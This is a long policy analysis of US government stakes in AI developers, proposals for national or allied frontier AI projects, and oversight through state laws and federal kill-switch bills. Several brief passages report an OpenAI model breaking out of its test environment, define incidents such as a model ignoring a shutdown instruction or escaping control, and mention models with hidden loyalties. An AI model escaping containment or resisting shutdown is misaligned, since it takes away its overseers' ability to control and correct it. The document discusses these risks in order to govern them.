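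Washington would also have to expect a reaction abroad. The analyst quoted by CTV News predicts that other countries would demand similar stakes as a condition of market access. Quartz says foreign customers might doubt that a developer part-owned by Washington could act independently, and compares this to American suspicion of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Intel, which made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, disclosed the risk that government ownership could expose it to foreign subsidy laws and other restrictions.

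### An owner that also makes the rules

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, fears that a government with a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would go easy on safety regulation and rescue the company if its bets failed. In November 2025 she asked the White House to promise not to bail out OpenAI or its competitors. The government pays nothing for a donated stake, so accepting one is not a bailout. Pressure for a bailout would come later, if millions of people were receiving dividends from a company that was running out of money.

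David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worries about the government's power over the companies. In a post on X that Ma quotes, Sacks wrote that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and that officials could use AI to watch people and enforce political conformity. His objection applies fully to the Sanders bill, which would give the state votes and board seats, but less to a 5% holding without votes. Refusing stakes would not remove the danger he describes, since the administration forced two Anthropic models off the market in June without owning any shares.

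Some people might reply that the government already has an interest in AI profits because it taxes them. The federal tax rate on company profits is 21%, so a developer with a taxable profit of $10 billion would owe up to $2.1 billion. A 5% shareholder's portion of the remaining $7.9 billion would be $395 million. By that measure, the stake adds fairly little to the government's existing interest.

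But a stake affects officials differently from a tax. A stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a particular reason to prefer it to its rivals, which taxes do not. Share prices also react immediately to news about regulation, even at a company that makes no profit and pays no tax. And an investment in a specific company brings political credit. Axios reported that Trump, pointing to the Intel deal, said he "should be a stockbroker".

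Intel is already an example of the overlap. Benzinga, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Lutnick had actively supported possible partnerships between Intel and large technology companies. Nvidia, one of the companies in talks with Intel, needs Lutnick's department to approve its chip exports to China. There is no evidence that he linked the partnerships to export approvals, but Nvidia would have had a reason to listen to him even if he never mentioned exports.

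The best systematic evidence comes from pollution and water regulation. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how American regulators treated thousands of publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break the Clean Air Act, and 20% less likely to be fined when they did. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones but were slightly less likely to face formal enforcement.

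Konisky and Teodoro suggest that a public utility finds it politically hard to raise prices to pay for compliance, and that regulators gain little by fining another part of government. These findings support Warren's concern about lenient enforcement, but they may apply less to an AI developer. The public bodies in the study owned their facilities outright, and many were local governments regulated by a state. A federal fund with 5% of a profit-seeking company would have a weaker interest, and the company could still raise its prices.

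General Motors is a closer precedent for a large listed company. The US Treasury put about $50 billion into the carmaker and owned 61% of it after its 2009 bankruptcy. The Treasury promised to stay out of daily management, put no government employees on the board, and vote only on major matters such as electing directors and approving mergers. It largely kept to those limits and sold its last shares in 2013, with an overall loss of more than $10 billion.

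The limits did not apply to Congress. In June 2009 Barney Frank, who chaired the House committee that oversees financial rescues, persuaded General Motors to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. It is less clear whether the shareholding affected safety regulation. The federal car-safety regulator failed to act on a faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars that the company's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The regulator's staff decided against a formal investigation in 2010, when the government was the main shareholder, but they had made the same decision in 2007, before it owned any shares.

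### Reducing the conflict

The simplest safeguard is a passive holding, in which the government does not use its shares to influence the company. Intel's terms require the government to vote with the board, which weakens this safeguard by helping the current directors keep their jobs. It would be better to split the government's votes in the same proportions as those of the other shareholders, so that if 60% of their votes supported a proposal, 60% of the government's would too. Passive terms still do more to protect the company from political orders than to protect the public from weak regulation, because the government gains when the share price rises.

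Independent trustees can reduce officials' control over the shares. In 2009 the US government placed its stake of nearly 80% in AIG in a trust with three outside trustees. Federal law also bars officials from voting the shares in the Thrift Savings Plan, the retirement fund for federal employees, so private managers vote them. Trustees of an AI fund could have long fixed terms, a duty to publish every vote, and no private contact with the agencies that test or restrict models. Even with these rules, a president could still want the fund to do well before an election.

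Anthropic's digital dividend would use taxes to let the public share in AI profits without giving the government a stake in a developer. The tax could apply equally to companies that never offered shares. It would raise less than a shareholding in the early years, when developers report losses but their shares are already valuable. Some conflict of interest would also remain, because people who received a yearly payment from AI taxes might oppose rules that reduced it. Anthropic has an interest in this approach because it might otherwise face demands for its shares, but taxation still does the least to mix the roles of owner and regulator.

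If Congress wants a fund despite these problems, it can make the conflict temporary. A statute could have the fund accept the same percentage of non-voting shares from every large developer, forbid any favour in return, and require trustees to sell a fifth of the original shares each year and invest the proceeds in a broad index of the world's companies. With a 5% stake in OpenAI at today's target price, trustees would sell about $12.5 billion of shares a year. The public would miss some of the gains if AI shares kept rising. After five years, though, officials could restrict a developer's model with little effect on the fund's value, and the dividends would no longer depend on one industry's success.

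## Putting frontier development under public control

Under public control, the government itself decides what a developer builds, who may use it and what stays secret, rather than influencing the company through votes and directors as a shareholder would. It can do much of this without owning any of the company, so The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it explains.

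### Five degrees of control

| Degree | Who owns the models | Who decides what to build | What becomes secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing companies by order | The companies | The companies, except where an order applies | Individual orders and tests |
| Government-led project with private contractors | Whoever the contracts name | A government programme office | The project, but not the contractors' other work |
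| Merged national project | The government, or a body it creates with the companies | One leadership that answers to the president | Nearly all frontier research |
| Allied project | A body that several states fund, perhaps with companies | The members, or a lead state that consults them | Most research, though members share some of it |
| Outright nationalisation | The state | The state, as owner | Whatever the state chooses |

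Who owns a developer and who directs its work can change separately. A merged project could leave private shareholders in place, and a nationalised company could keep selling a chatbot to the public.

Since 2024, some AI policy researchers have predicted "soft nationalisation", in which the US government extends its control in small steps and takes ownership only as a last resort. The steps might include placing officials inside companies, approving large training runs and restricting customers. The term describes 2026 fairly well. In June, officials restricted three models from two companies without buying a share in either. The danger is that Congress may never vote on the government's total control, because each step looks modest.

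### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to organise industry for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates the powers that matter for AI:

- Priority: the president can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders. If an agency ordered a fifth of a developer's computing capacity, other customers would have to share the rest. The government uses this power regularly, including for software.
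- Compulsory contracts and allocation: the president can make a company accept an order, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. The wording is very broad, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.
- Information: the government can require companies to report on their activities. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on this power.

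In February 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in their contract dispute. Rozenshtein explains that the legality of using it would have depended on what Hegseth ordered.

Hegseth might have demanded the existing Claude model without the contract's limits on use. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it did not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. The Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

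An order to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would be harder for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers under unclear statutes. The company could argue that its training choices are protected speech, though that question is unsettled.

Refusing an order can be a crime, so a developer would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain risk designation, so no court had to decide. Even an unused power can change a company's behaviour if its lawyers are unsure they would win.

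Congress can respond by narrowing the Act or declining to renew it. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). When Hegseth made his threat, the Act was due to expire in September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still using it to fund projects in late October, including a gas pipeline. That funding does not prove that the compulsory powers are still in force, so a company that received an order would need to check.

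### Seizure and compensation

None of these powers lets the president take over a company. President Truman tried on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep an imminent strike from interrupting weapons production during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes.

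Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. A president has the most power when Congress has authorised the action and the least when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has said nothing, the extent of the president's power is uncertain.

In 1952 two statutes allowed the president to take property for defence under certain conditions, but the government's lawyers conceded that Truman had not met them. One was the original Defense Production Act, whose seizure power Congress let lapse in 1953. The other, a military draft law, still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for "articles or materials", so it is doubtful that it would apply to an AI model. A president who seized OpenAI without a new statute would therefore risk losing in court, as Truman did.

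But a court victory would help a developer less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back after 55 days. A developer could get its data centres back too, but a judge could not be certain that officials had deleted every copy of its model.

Even with a statute, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation, normally the market value, when it takes private property. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, the two companies would cost $2.75 trillion, about two-fifths of what the federal government spends in a year. Google's AI work would be harder to price because it is part of a much larger business.

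The government could instead leave the companies in private hands and ban frontier training outside its own project. The owners could then claim that the ban had in effect taken their property. In judging such claims, courts weigh how much value the owner lost, what investors could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. People who invested in a frontier developer would have a serious argument if the ban reduced it to reselling government models.

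### Would one project be safer than several?

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a national "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. It called for long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for AI under the Defense Production Act's ordering system. It did not ask the government to take over the companies.

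Supporters of a single project argue that it would be more secure, end the race between companies and let elected officials make the decisions. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

On security, a merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Better security does not require a merger, because the government could give several companies the same protection or require them to meet the same standard.

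A merger would do more to stop American companies from cutting corners to beat each other, although teams inside the project could still compete. Regulation could also slow that race. But competition has some safety benefits, because it gives companies a reason to expose each other's faults. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, for example, and Anthropic tested rivals' models in its own defence. With a single secret project, nobody outside would have a comparable model or a commercial reason to look for faults.

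The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, and pooling the companies' computers would extend that lead to 18 months. The project could then pause longer for safety work and still stay ahead. But if China responded by pooling its own computers and gained 9 months, the American lead would shrink to 9 months. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in 2025 that a rival might also sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres.

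Barnett and Scher reject a national project, but they rate it better than light regulation at preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists, because fewer people could get hold of the models. They rate it worse on the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule, and equally bad on the risk of losing control of AI.

Democratic control is the most attractive argument for a public project, since nobody elected the companies' executives. But a secret project would probably answer only to the president and a few officials. Forethought fears that this group could use exclusive access to advanced AI to hold on to power, perhaps through a model with hidden loyalties that outsiders could not detect. In the post that Ma quotes, David Sacks objects to nationalisation out of a similar fear of what he called a "central government AI".

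The government could reduce the concentration by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell them. But officials could later withdraw that permission, whereas a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good models to survive.

Forethought's paper concludes that centralising development is probably harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It also predicts more bureaucracy and less innovation. People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome slower progress, but the commission wanted a national project to speed up development. If the project is created partly to beat China, its leaders may find it politically difficult to pause even when they have a safe lead.

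### A US-led partnership with allies

An allied project might keep the security benefits while making it harder for one government to abuse its power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) describes one in detail. The members would be the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Private partners could include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines.

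They would jointly pay for a cluster, a large group of computers that work together to train a model. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. It would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, 5 gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. The cluster would be in the United States, and US security agencies would protect it.

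The project would grow in five stages:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before manufacturers have made them.
2. The partnership builds a first cluster and trains a frontier model, with risk assessments beforehand and tests throughout.
3. If this works, the members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and model.
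4. Company and national projects join. The partnership gets the newest chips first, and eventually perhaps all of them, so companies outside it cannot train models at the frontier.
5. The partnership becomes a place to negotiate monitoring arrangements with rivals such as China, which do not join.

Belfield says more about who could use the finished model than about who would legally own it. The partnership could keep the weights and let users in member countries send requests to the model. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access. He compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to monitored power stations. The US government would get the most access, and companies could profit under terms settled before they joined.

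Belfield ranks the partnership against a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind the American project, and last on feasibility.

The plan is weakest on decision-making. Belfield expects Washington to decide after notifying or consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw but would have no formal vote. Yet much of the project's claimed safety depends on the partners restraining Washington. Their threat to leave would weaken once they had spent $100 billion on a cluster in Texas, because they could not take it with them.

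The financial argument has also weakened. Belfield reasoned that training would soon cost too much for almost any company, which would make governments useful as investors. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion in a single share listing. Governments may still have to help with power and security, but companies with that much private money have less reason to accept a partnership that would absorb their research.

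Strict security would also be hard on staff. Belfield describes intrusive background checks, travel restrictions, and windowless rooms without phones, and notes that many secure facilities admit only citizens. American developers depend heavily on researchers born abroad, so a citizens-only rule could exclude some of the people the project most needs.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies firmer rights. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founding members the paper suggests, the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree.

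The paper adds technical controls to its voting rules. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could use the model alone. This is a much better safeguard than a right to be consulted, if engineers can make it work. But it might also let a hostile government that came to power in one member country, or a spy there, shut down the project.

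Forethought's 2024 paper leaned against centralisation, while this later paper tentatively favours an international project. It considers a coalition less likely than a single government to become authoritarian, but still lists concentrated power among its main concerns.

### Testing the historical models

Supporters of a public project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Forethought prefers the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications system.

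| | Manhattan Project | Comsat and Intelsat | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the expertise | Mostly universities and industrial companies | American companies and government agencies | A few private developers |
| Who paid | The US government | Comsat's investors and Intelsat's members | Mostly private investors and customers |
| Who could leave | Individual scientists, though secrecy rules still bound them | Members, but few could build a rival system | Researchers easily, companies with difficulty |

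The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and the government was the only customer for the result. The chemical company DuPont built plutonium reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. DuPont did not have to give up an existing business, whereas in a national AI project the government would ask developers to surrender their main product. The government also kept the work secret from most of Congress, and even from the vice president, which makes the project a poor model for democratic control. Britain and Canada contributed scientists, but the United States cut off their access to its nuclear secrets after the war, a relevant precedent for any ally considering Belfield's partnership.

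Intelsat is a closer parallel to AI because satellites were both commercially and strategically valuable. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it worked. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board. Comsat raised $200 million from investors. In 1964 the United States and its allies formed Intelsat, which Comsat managed. Other companies built the satellites under contract.

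The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For certain decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

Intelsat's founders moved quickly because they started as a small group and postponed the hardest questions. The system reached global coverage in 1969. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and ended Comsat's role as manager after a transition period. The United States had agreed to give up influence later in return for control at the start. It might refuse a similar trade for AI if it thought an early lead could become permanent.

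Intelsat also began before anyone had built a commercial satellite network. AT&T, the telephone company, had plans for one, and Congress acted partly to prevent the company from gaining a monopoly. AI developers, by contrast, already have products, customers and shareholders. Armed forces could also run separate satellites for secret communications, whereas the same AI model can help a business write software and an army attack a network. Forethought acknowledges that military uses make sharing harder and suggests starting with a few close allies.

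America's allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over satellites in the 1960s, when Europe lacked the technology to build a rival system. American AI depends on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

The companies have less freedom to leave the US. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* explains that a president could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop a developer from moving its money or model weights abroad, without a vote in Congress. But the government cannot force researchers to work for it. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. Although the board had full legal authority over the company, it reinstated him within five days.

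## Providing outside oversight of both parties

Officials and developers know more about their arrangements than anyone else, and when something goes wrong, both can gain from keeping quiet. Suppose CAISI tests a model, misses a serious flaw and tells the company that it has no concerns. Two months after the launch, the company's engineers find the flaw. Announcing it would drive away customers and embarrass the testers, so both sides would prefer a quiet repair, and the customers might never learn that they had been at risk.

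Governments and developers have a reason to speak publicly about their dealings when they are in dispute. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's negotiations with the War Department, for example, comes from the lawsuits. Outsiders therefore tend to learn least about arrangements in which relations are good, and officials may also be slowest to report a fault in those arrangements.

### The checks that already exist

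Congressional hearings have produced some of the best evidence about AI deals. At hearings in 2026, Jeffrey Kessler admitted that the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review, and an Nvidia lawyer said the company never paid the 15% on its H20 sales. Witnesses who lie to Congress can go to prison, which makes testimony more reliable than a press release. But the majority party controls the committees and their subpoenas, and it may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. The five Democratic senators who wrote to the White House about its review standards could not compel an answer.

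Congress also controls funding and could make CAISI's next budget depend on the centre publishing its evaluations. Such conditions work poorly on arrangements that cost the government nothing, such as the September accord. Companies can also weaken them by giving agencies resources. In June, Anthropic promised computing power for government testing, and testers who rely on a developer's computers depend less on Congress. Agencies generally need legal authority to supplement their budgets in this way, so a committee could ask the Commerce Department which law allows it.

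The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, can demand agency records and interview staff. In July 2025 it reported that uses of generative AI at the agencies it examined had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. It can follow a contract or grant from first payment to last, but it has little to audit in a pledge, because no agency has spent money or taken on a duty. It also has no general right to enter a private company and read its files.

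Inspectors general can see classified records. In December 2025 the War Department's inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of a planned military strike from his personal phone. The same office could examine how he came to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But its independence has been less secure since January 2025, when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the department's own, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The White House has no inspector general, so it has none to review its own staff's negotiations with developers.

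Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold properly classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court made the business exemption easier to use. It held that information can be confidential if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, even if its release would cause no substantial competitive harm. Marking every page of a testing agreement "confidential" therefore helps a developer's case for withholding it. The agency must still release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so a requester should ask for the clauses on dates, duties and termination even if the technical annex is withheld.

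The Act covers only records that exist, so a phone call between a cabinet secretary and a chief executive may leave nothing to request except a diary entry. It also excludes White House staff who only advise the president. In March 2025 a judge found that the Department of Government Efficiency, then run from the White House, was probably subject to the Act because it appeared to wield substantial power of its own. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which narrowed the evidence the department had to hand over. A request to the Super Intelligence Force could lead to the same dispute. Requesters can avoid some of it by writing to the Federal Trade Commission and the other agencies whose officials lead the group.

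Courts can cancel a decision and make officials explain it, as Judge Rita Lin did in Anthropic's California case. But a judge needs a decision to review and someone with a right to sue. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, so there was no order to cancel. The customer that sued over Fable 5 dropped its case when access returned.

Published conflict-of-interest waivers can also help outsiders oversee the government. In 2025 the White House gave David Sacks, then its AI adviser, waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency policy while he kept some investments. Because the waivers were public, critics could examine the White House's reasoning. But the main criminal conflict-of-interest statute does not apply to the president or vice president, and Trump personally negotiated the Nvidia payment and the Intel stake.

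All these checks work best on arrangements that produce a signed document, a payment or a formal decision. An informal request backed by the government's general power may produce none of these.

### What three state laws add

A statute can create a record where none exists by requiring a company to publish a document or report an incident, whether or not the company has a deal with anyone. It can also give an official who is not party to any deal the power to sue.

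California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that developers must publish a framework covering internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to incidents, and review it every year. Before they release or modify a frontier model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, its intended uses and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Large developers are legally required to follow their own frameworks, though a company can make this duty easy to meet by promising little in its framework.

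New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. It applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must report a serious incident to New York within 72 hours of learning of it. California generally allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

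Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits begin only in 2028, so the outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the September accord will start work before any statutory audit begins.

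The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million in annual revenue and 0.005% of $20 billion. The publicity and the cost of an investigation may deter a large developer more than the fine.

Public access is limited too. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so citizens will depend on the state's summaries. These laws mainly improve the information state officials receive, and none sets up a routine process for approving or blocking a model's release.

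### Who could block a model under the federal bills?

Several proposals in Congress would grant this power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would give it to the commerce secretary. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also bipartisan, would give it to the homeland security secretary. Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that this draft would let the government block a model only by persuading a court.

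| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A court, at the government's request |
| What officials must show | An imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary determination is enough for an order of up to 45 days | That a serious incident has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
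| How the developer can object | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal district court once the order is final | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, and an appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | It can dispute the government's evidence in court |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

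Suppose the bill had been law during the June action against Fable 5, and the Commerce Department had issued a provisional order on 12 June. Anthropic could have applied for a hearing until 22 June, and the department would then have had 30 days to decide. The order could have lasted until 27 July. No court could have examined the evidence until the department made the order final, although Anthropic could have argued that the statute was unconstitutional. The real controls lasted 18 days, so under the bill the department could have imposed the same controls for just as long without a judge reviewing the evidence.

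Anthropic would still have been better off under the bill than it was in June. The order would have had to state its preliminary basis, the circumstances that created the danger and the conditions for lifting it. Congress would have received a copy within three days. At the hearing, the department would have had to prove its case and show Anthropic the information it had relied on. Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, might not have been enough, because the bill disregards already public information only if people can get it from something other than a foundation model.

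Another clause would restrain the government more, by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", and a developer could sue over an action that did not follow the procedure. A company in OpenAI's position might therefore be able to challenge an informal request. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason, such as the danger Lutnick cited in June that foreign military intelligence services would get the models. A court would then have to decide whether that was in substance the same concern.

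The AI Kill Switch Act would not have applied to Fable, because the secretary can act only after a "covered incident". Examples include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that the developer did not intend, and a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers a model's escape from a test. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment the week before the sponsors introduced the bill.

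This bill also provides weaker review inside the government. A petition does not suspend the order, and it fails if the secretary does not answer within five days. A company that disobeyed the order could owe up to $20 million a day, compared with $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which also allows prison sentences for wilful violations.

Under Anthropic's approach, a neutral decision-maker rules first, and judges can act within hours when they have to. But a judge in an emergency would hear technical claims that neither side had time to test, and would probably defer to officials on national security anyway. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It might work better to let the secretary stop a model immediately and require a judge to examine the evidence within, say, five days. That would keep the speed of the House bills and remove the 45-day gap.

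None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, dates the other bill's introduction to 23 July. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Stan reported that the Senate draft from September would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

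### What Congress might take away from the states

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer law and set rules for their own purchases.

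A single national rule would spare companies three sets of paperwork. Its fines would also be higher, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million. But the public would depend more on one administration. The commerce secretary, who also negotiates with developers and promotes their exports, would appoint the bill's main regulator, an under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other under secretary in the department needs Senate confirmation.

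State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules. This safeguard is valuable, but a state's case would stop if the US attorney general later sued over the same violations. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore bring its own case and settle for a small penalty.

Staff are often the only people outside the negotiations who know what both sides did, but the FRONTIER Act would protect them less than its sponsors easily could. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill has no channel for whistleblowers to report violations. California's law, by contrast, does protect whistleblowers.

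### Private overseers, and who pays them

Government agencies struggle to hire enough AI specialists, so several proposals would give much of the oversight to private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a government commission that licenses several competing organisations. Each would write safety standards and audit its member companies once a year. Joining would be voluntary, but members would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

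Ball argues that without such a system, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, one unusual case at a time. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when a caller commits fraud. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful companies, or a developer's own use of a model. A company whose model escaped from a test and broke into someone else's computers could therefore still face a claim. Victims of misuse would bear the losses. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital would generally have to sue the criminal, who might be impossible to find.

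Competition between these organisations could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. To discourage this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent organisation's licence, which would strip all its members of their legal protection. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a lax overseer. Ball calls this penalty a blunt instrument, and it becomes harder to use as an organisation grows. If one body certified the four largest developers, revoking its licence over one company's failure would expose all four to lawsuits, and officials might decide that the disruption would be too great.

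OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the government more of the work. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, and developers would publish the findings and their responses. CAISI would also certify private assessors for periodic reviews of matters such as internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself. A separate independent auditor would check each large developer every year. Unlike Ball, OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability, but it wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

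Under this plan CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that CAISI's capacity therefore limits how effective the requirement can be. Suppose five developers each release a covered model every two months, for a total of 30 a year, and CAISI can finish only 20 evaluations on time. Ten models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Developers would then benefit from an underfunded CAISI, although OpenAI has asked Congress to fund it properly. A short automatic extension of missed deadlines would weaken the incentive to keep CAISI underfunded. The institute adds that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Americans for Responsible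 Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* likewise recommends that the government assess models until a private market exists, and keep the power to act afterwards.

The industry-backed audit body that Google proposed would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, whereas an AI developer facing punishment could leave a voluntary body.

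Credit-rating agencies are a worse precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The SEC's official recognition of the main agencies made their ratings more influential, because many investors relied on them to meet legal requirements, but it did not make the ratings more accurate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a federal investigation, found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

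The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this outcome among the licensed assessors that the largest developers would have to hire. Assessors would have to prove their independence from the industry and could lose their licences if models they had verified proved unsafe. The GAO would report every year on whether they were independent. Yet each developer would choose its own assessor. The bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would remove one reason to be careful. Assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an optimistic forecast of benefits could justify a larger danger.

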